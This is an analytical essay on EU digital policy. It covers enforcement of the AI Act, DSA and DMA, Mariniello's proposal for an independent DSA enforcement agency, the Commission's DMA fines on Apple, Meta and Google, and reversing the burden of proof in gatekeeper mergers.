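Vittorio Colao criticises the AI Act from a business perspective but supports some digital rules. He used to run the telecoms company Vodafone, was Italy's minister for digital affairs in 2021 and 2022, and now works for the investment firm General Atlantic. According to Constantin (2026), *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright*, he told an audience in Turin on 9 October 2026 that the Act was well intentioned but too complicated to implement, and that the 2026 amendments had not simplified the rules enough. His firm could gain from lighter rules on technology companies, but he also defended copyright against AI companies and called the DSA "a pillar of digital democracy", which suggests that his firm's interests don't fully explain his views.

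Colao and Mariniello both think that the AI Act requires too much of companies in advance and that public authorities may not be able to enforce it. Both want someone to be held responsible for harm, although Colao was speaking of false and harmful content online and did not propose new liability rules for AI. But Colao said that regulation was holding back AI in Europe, while Mariniello thinks it plays a marginal role.

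They also differ on how often the rules should change. Colao wants a quicker policy cycle, run by competent people, many of them from the private sector. Mariniello asked for agile policymaking in 2022, but in March 2026 he criticised China for issuing decree after decree as new problems appear, arguing that the uncertainty discourages investment. Liability rules partly avoid this problem. A rule that makes companies pay for the harm their defective products cause can apply to an AI agent that nobody had imagined when the rule was written, whereas a list of high-risk uses has to be amended for each new use.

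## Who does he think should enforce the rules on large platforms?

Mariniello wants an independent agency to take over the European Commission's part in enforcing the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and wider risks online. The Commission would keep enforcing the Digital Markets Act, which sets the duties of gatekeepers, and, for now, its share of the AI Act. He makes this proposal in his later work for Bruegel, as none of the fifteen chapters in *Digital Economic Policy* is devoted to enforcement.

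### Who enforces the rules today

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its EU headquarters leads, so Ireland's regulator handles many of the biggest cases. Under the later laws, the Commission deals with the largest companies itself.

| Law | The Commission's role | National authorities' role | Maximum fine for a large company, as a share of worldwide annual turnover |
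|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | None in individual cases | Investigate and fine | 4% |
| DMA | Designates gatekeepers, investigates and fines | Can investigate and pass on evidence | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches |
| DSA | Supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Supervise smaller services | 6% |
| AI Act | Supervises makers of general-purpose models | Supervise most high-risk systems | 3% for makers of general-purpose models |

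TikTok, for example, answers to the Irish authority for its use of personal data and to the Commission for the risks its design creates. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA.

### The agency he proposes

The Commission also negotiates trade deals, drafts laws and runs industrial policy. In Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), Mariniello argued that this mix of jobs exposes it to blackmail, because a foreign government can offer better trade terms in return for softer enforcement. He also feared that officials who want Europe to rely less on American technology might punish American companies too harshly. At that point he wanted a new authority to enforce the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act.

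Five months later, in Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), he narrowed the proposal to the DSA. The DMA is so close to competition law that the Commission's experts in both fields need to work together, and separate enforcers might punish a company twice for the same conduct. The AI Act is still changing, and the Commission needs its AI specialists to help draft the amendments. The DSA is more stable, and it attracts the most political pressure because it affects speech. Staff of a US congressional committee called it a foreign censorship threat, and Poland's president vetoed the national law needed to apply it.

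Under the plan, the Commission would still decide which platforms fall under the strictest rules and make the final decisions on broad principles. The agency would set technical standards for audits, demand information, inspect platforms, decide whether they had broken the law, fine them and order remedies.

Mariniello models his proposed agency on AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, which will supervise 40 financial groups directly. AMLA's chair can be removed only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and the companies AMLA supervises pay fees towards its costs. The largest platforms already pay the Commission a similar fee under the DSA. AMLA expects to employ just over 400 people, or about ten for each group, so Mariniello estimates that an agency for the 21 platforms and search engines then on the DSA list would need 200 to 250.

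He expects the agency to take three or four years to set up. Even if work had begun when he published the brief in March 2026, the agency would not be ready before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. The proposal is therefore mainly protection against future governments. He suggests that turning the existing board of national DSA enforcers into the agency would be quicker, but that board would need radical changes to become independent of the Commission.

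### How weak is enforcement now?

Mariniello admits that there is little factual evidence of bad enforcement, because few cases have finished and it is hard to prove that the Commission should have opened an investigation when it did not. His one suggestive case is from August 2025, when the social network X sent the Commission a risk assessment of its service that did not mention that its AI model, Grok, could make sexualised images of minors. Such images flooded X in January 2026.

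His examples of the Commission giving way to trade threats are weak support for creating an enforcement agency. In 2012 the Commission retreated from charging foreign flights for their emissions, in 2021 it suspended work on a digital levy, and in 2024 it weakened a proposed cloud security scheme. Each time it changed or shelved a rule, which an enforcement agency could not have prevented.

More direct evidence on the DMA comes from Küsters's *The Digital Markets Act under US Pressure*, which found that the Commission's overall DMA activity rose 18% after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, while formal enforcement decisions fell 37%. Records of workshops with interested parties dropped from 12 to 4. These declines are consistent with a retreat under pressure, but a new law may also produce an unusually high number of formal decisions in its early period.

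The Commission's defenders can point to July 2026, when it fined Google €890 million. *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (McNeil, 2026) reports that Trump was threatening retaliation at the time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said "we will not hesitate to use our tools". But the Commission had aimed to reach a decision on Google by 25 March 2025, so it was 16 months late. The fine shows that the Commission can stand up to Washington, though the delay may itself have been a concession.

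### Would an agency resist pressure better?

Mariniello uses a simple game to argue that an agency would make American threats pointless. In an invented example that satisfies his assumptions, the EU gains 3 from enforcing the rules and the United States loses 2, while in a trade war the EU loses 5 and the United States loses 4.

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU +3, US −2 |
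| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Tariffs always leave the United States 4 worse off, so if it follows its interests it won't impose them, and the EU can safely enforce its rules. But if the United States convinces the EU that it will retaliate against any enforcement, the EU has to choose between −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives in. With an independent agency, the Commission can no longer offer to stop enforcement, so the United States has to choose between −6 with tariffs and −2 without them. Game theorists call this "burning the bridge", after an army that has to fight because it cannot retreat.

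The strategy works only if the United States eventually stops retaliating. If it doesn't, the EU is left with −2, when it could have had 0 by giving in. Mariniello himself cites American car tariffs in 2025 that hurt American manufacturers. He replies that such retaliation cannot last, and gives the example of Britain. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain over an investigation of X by Ofcom, the independent regulator, which the British government could not have called off. The example shows that the United States still makes threats when a regulator is independent, but it doesn't show that those threats fail. The United States could also press EU lawmakers to weaken the DSA, and the agency would then have to enforce the weaker law.

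An agency that is independent of politicians may still be swayed by companies. Mariniello cites a study by Lambert, which found that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. Those regulators include the Federal Reserve, which is independent of the government. Research on competition authorities is more encouraging. Koop and Hanretty found that more independent authorities in 30 OECD countries had better reputations for the quality of their work. Ma found that independence improved antitrust enforcement, but not when it existed only on paper. An independent agency would probably help against political pressure if governments left it alone in practice, but it would need other protections against lobbying, such as limits on staff moving to jobs at the platforms.

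### Who would control it, and is it legal?

Companies could appeal the agency's decisions to the EU courts, as they already can with the Commission's. The courts sometimes rule against the Commission. Bellissens reports that in June 2026 the General Court partly upheld Meta's challenge to its gatekeeper status, though it kept the designation of Messenger. A month later the court dismissed Apple's challenge over the App Store and the iPhone's operating system, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

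But courts are better at correcting too much enforcement than too little. A company that is fined has a reason to sue, whereas users may never learn that the agency chose not to open an investigation. The European Parliament would therefore need to question the agency about the cases it dropped as well as the ones it won. Mariniello also recognises that an outside agency may have less influence than Commission officials when the EU drafts new laws.

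The EU can create the agency without changing its treaties, although it would have to amend the DSA. The main legal obstacle is the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment that stopped EU institutions from handing broad policy choices to outside bodies. The Court of Justice relaxed the doctrine in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets authority restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The court accepted that an agency may have some discretion if the law sets clear criteria and judges can review its decisions. AMLA's power to fine banks suggests that a DSA agency could be legal too.

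An agency enforcing the DSA can measure how quickly a platform removes illegal posts, but deciding whether the platform has done enough to protect an election requires much more judgement. Mariniello responds that the Commission narrows such choices by publishing guidelines. This makes transferring enforcement to an agency easier to defend in court, but it also lets the Commission soften enforcement under pressure by rewriting the guidelines.

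### Other plans for reform

Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and the independent analyst Maria Koomen made a similar call in September 2026. Their paper, as reported by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, proposes a Digital Enforcement Agency with a wider role than the one Mariniello proposes, because more than 300 EU and national bodies now share the work and many lack staff or expertise. Mariniello deliberately leaves aside the division of work between EU and national authorities. Zenner and Koomen would begin with a temporary forum for cooperation, then create the agency, and make it fully independent only after a treaty change.

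Bertuzzi notes that Brussels and national governments have resisted giving up their powers, and that governments have not wanted to pay for a large new body. This resistance is also an obstacle to Mariniello's plan. But ministers from 13 countries discussed a single digital regulator in autumn 2025, so opposition may be weakening.

A cheaper option is to reform the Commission from within. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, recommends separate teams for writing laws, enforcing them, evaluating them and running industrial policy. This would keep expertise within the Commission and could start much sooner. But the enforcement team would presumably still answer to commissioners who care about trade, and Ma's finding about formal independence gives reason to doubt that it would resist them. CERRE's more ambitious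 option is to split the Commission into separate bodies, including an impartial regulator.

### Fines under the DMA

Mariniello would leave the DMA with the Commission, so the same institution would still fine Apple, Meta and Google and negotiate with Washington. A month before the first DMA fines, he argued in Bruegel's *Geopolitics and fines for breaches of the EU's Digital Markets Act* (2025) that the Commission should not back down under American pressure, which he saw as a reason to make fines larger.

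A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least equal to the profit from breaking the law. If a breach earns €100 million and the chance of a fine is 50%, the fine must be at least €200 million. If political pressure leads the Commission to investigate less and the chance falls to 20%, the fine must rise to €500 million. Mariniello also assumed that Trump would find a €300 million fine as unacceptable as one of €2 billion, so the Commission would gain nothing by choosing the smaller one.

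The arithmetic is sound, but a Commission too nervous to investigate probably won't impose larger fines either. A Bruegel newsletter described the first two fines as relatively small. Apple's €500 million fine was less than 0.2% of its annual sales, far below the 10% maximum.

| Company | Date of decision | Fine | Breach | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | April 2025 | €500m | Restricting app developers from directing customers to offers outside the App Store | Appealed in July 2025 |
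| Meta | April 2025 | €200m | Making users pay or accept the use of their data for advertising | Appealed in July 2025 |
| Google | July 2026 | €460m | Favouring its own services in search results | Said it would appeal |
| Google | July 2026 | €430m | Restricting app developers from directing customers to offers outside Google Play | Said it would appeal |

Apple argues that the Commission misread the law and had no legal basis for a fine, according to MLex's *Apple challenges DMA non-compliance fine at EU court* (2025). An online tracker's entry, *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*, listed no judgment in Meta's case by mid-October 2026. Gupta points out in *Google fined €890M in the first Digital Markets Act ruling on self-preferencing* that Google's appeal would not suspend its duty to comply.

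The orders that come with the fines may matter more than the money. The European Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or risk further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google had already begun testing changes to its search results. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained in a blog post quoted by KQED that compliance meant removing features Europeans love, such as instant hotel prices. If he is right, helping Google's rivals also means taking away features that users value.

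### Making gatekeepers prove that acquisitions are harmless

Gatekeepers can also avoid competition by buying companies before they become rivals. Bruegel's *Which mergers should the European Commission review under the Digital Markets Act?* (2022) counted 1,149 firms that large platforms bought between 1987 and July 2022. The Commission reviewed only 21 of these deals, mostly because the others fell below the turnover threshold in EU merger law. The DMA now requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned deals, but gives the Commission no new power to stop them.

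In March 2025 Mariniello proposed letting the Commission examine any acquisition by a gatekeeper and requiring the gatekeeper to prove that the deal is harmless. Normally the Commission has to prove that a deal would harm competition. Others had suggested similar reversals before him, and the Open Markets Institute asks for one that covers dominant firms in general in *'Magic Words' Risk Undermining Significant Progress in Merger Review Guidelines*.

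Suppose the owner of a huge photo-sharing app wants to buy a start-up with €3 million in annual sales. Today the deal would normally escape EU review because the start-up is so small. If the Commission could review it but had to prove harm, it might know only that the start-up had 400,000 users and was growing fast. That would be too little to prove harm, so the deal would go through. But the buyer's own analysts may have predicted that the start-up would reach 30 million users and take customers from the app. If the buyer had to prove that the deal was harmless, it would need to explain why the start-up was not a threat, when its best evidence suggested that it was. The Commission could then block the deal.

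The strength of Mariniello's proposal is that it gives the buyer, who has the most information, a reason to share it. A buyer whose forecasts showed the start-up failing would gladly hand them over. But when even the buyer can't tell how a start-up will do, the Commission might block the deal for lack of proof. Investors who hope to sell to a large platform would then have less reason to fund new companies.

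Moving the burden of proof also doesn't settle what the buyer must prove. Suppose everyone agrees that the start-up has a 20% chance of becoming a rival that would save consumers €500 million. The buyer can show that harm is unlikely, yet the expected loss is €100 million. Nazzini, in *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, supports the British competition authority's decision not to block mergers because of expected losses when harm is improbable. If the EU took the same view, gatekeepers could still buy many promising start-ups, because most start-ups fail.
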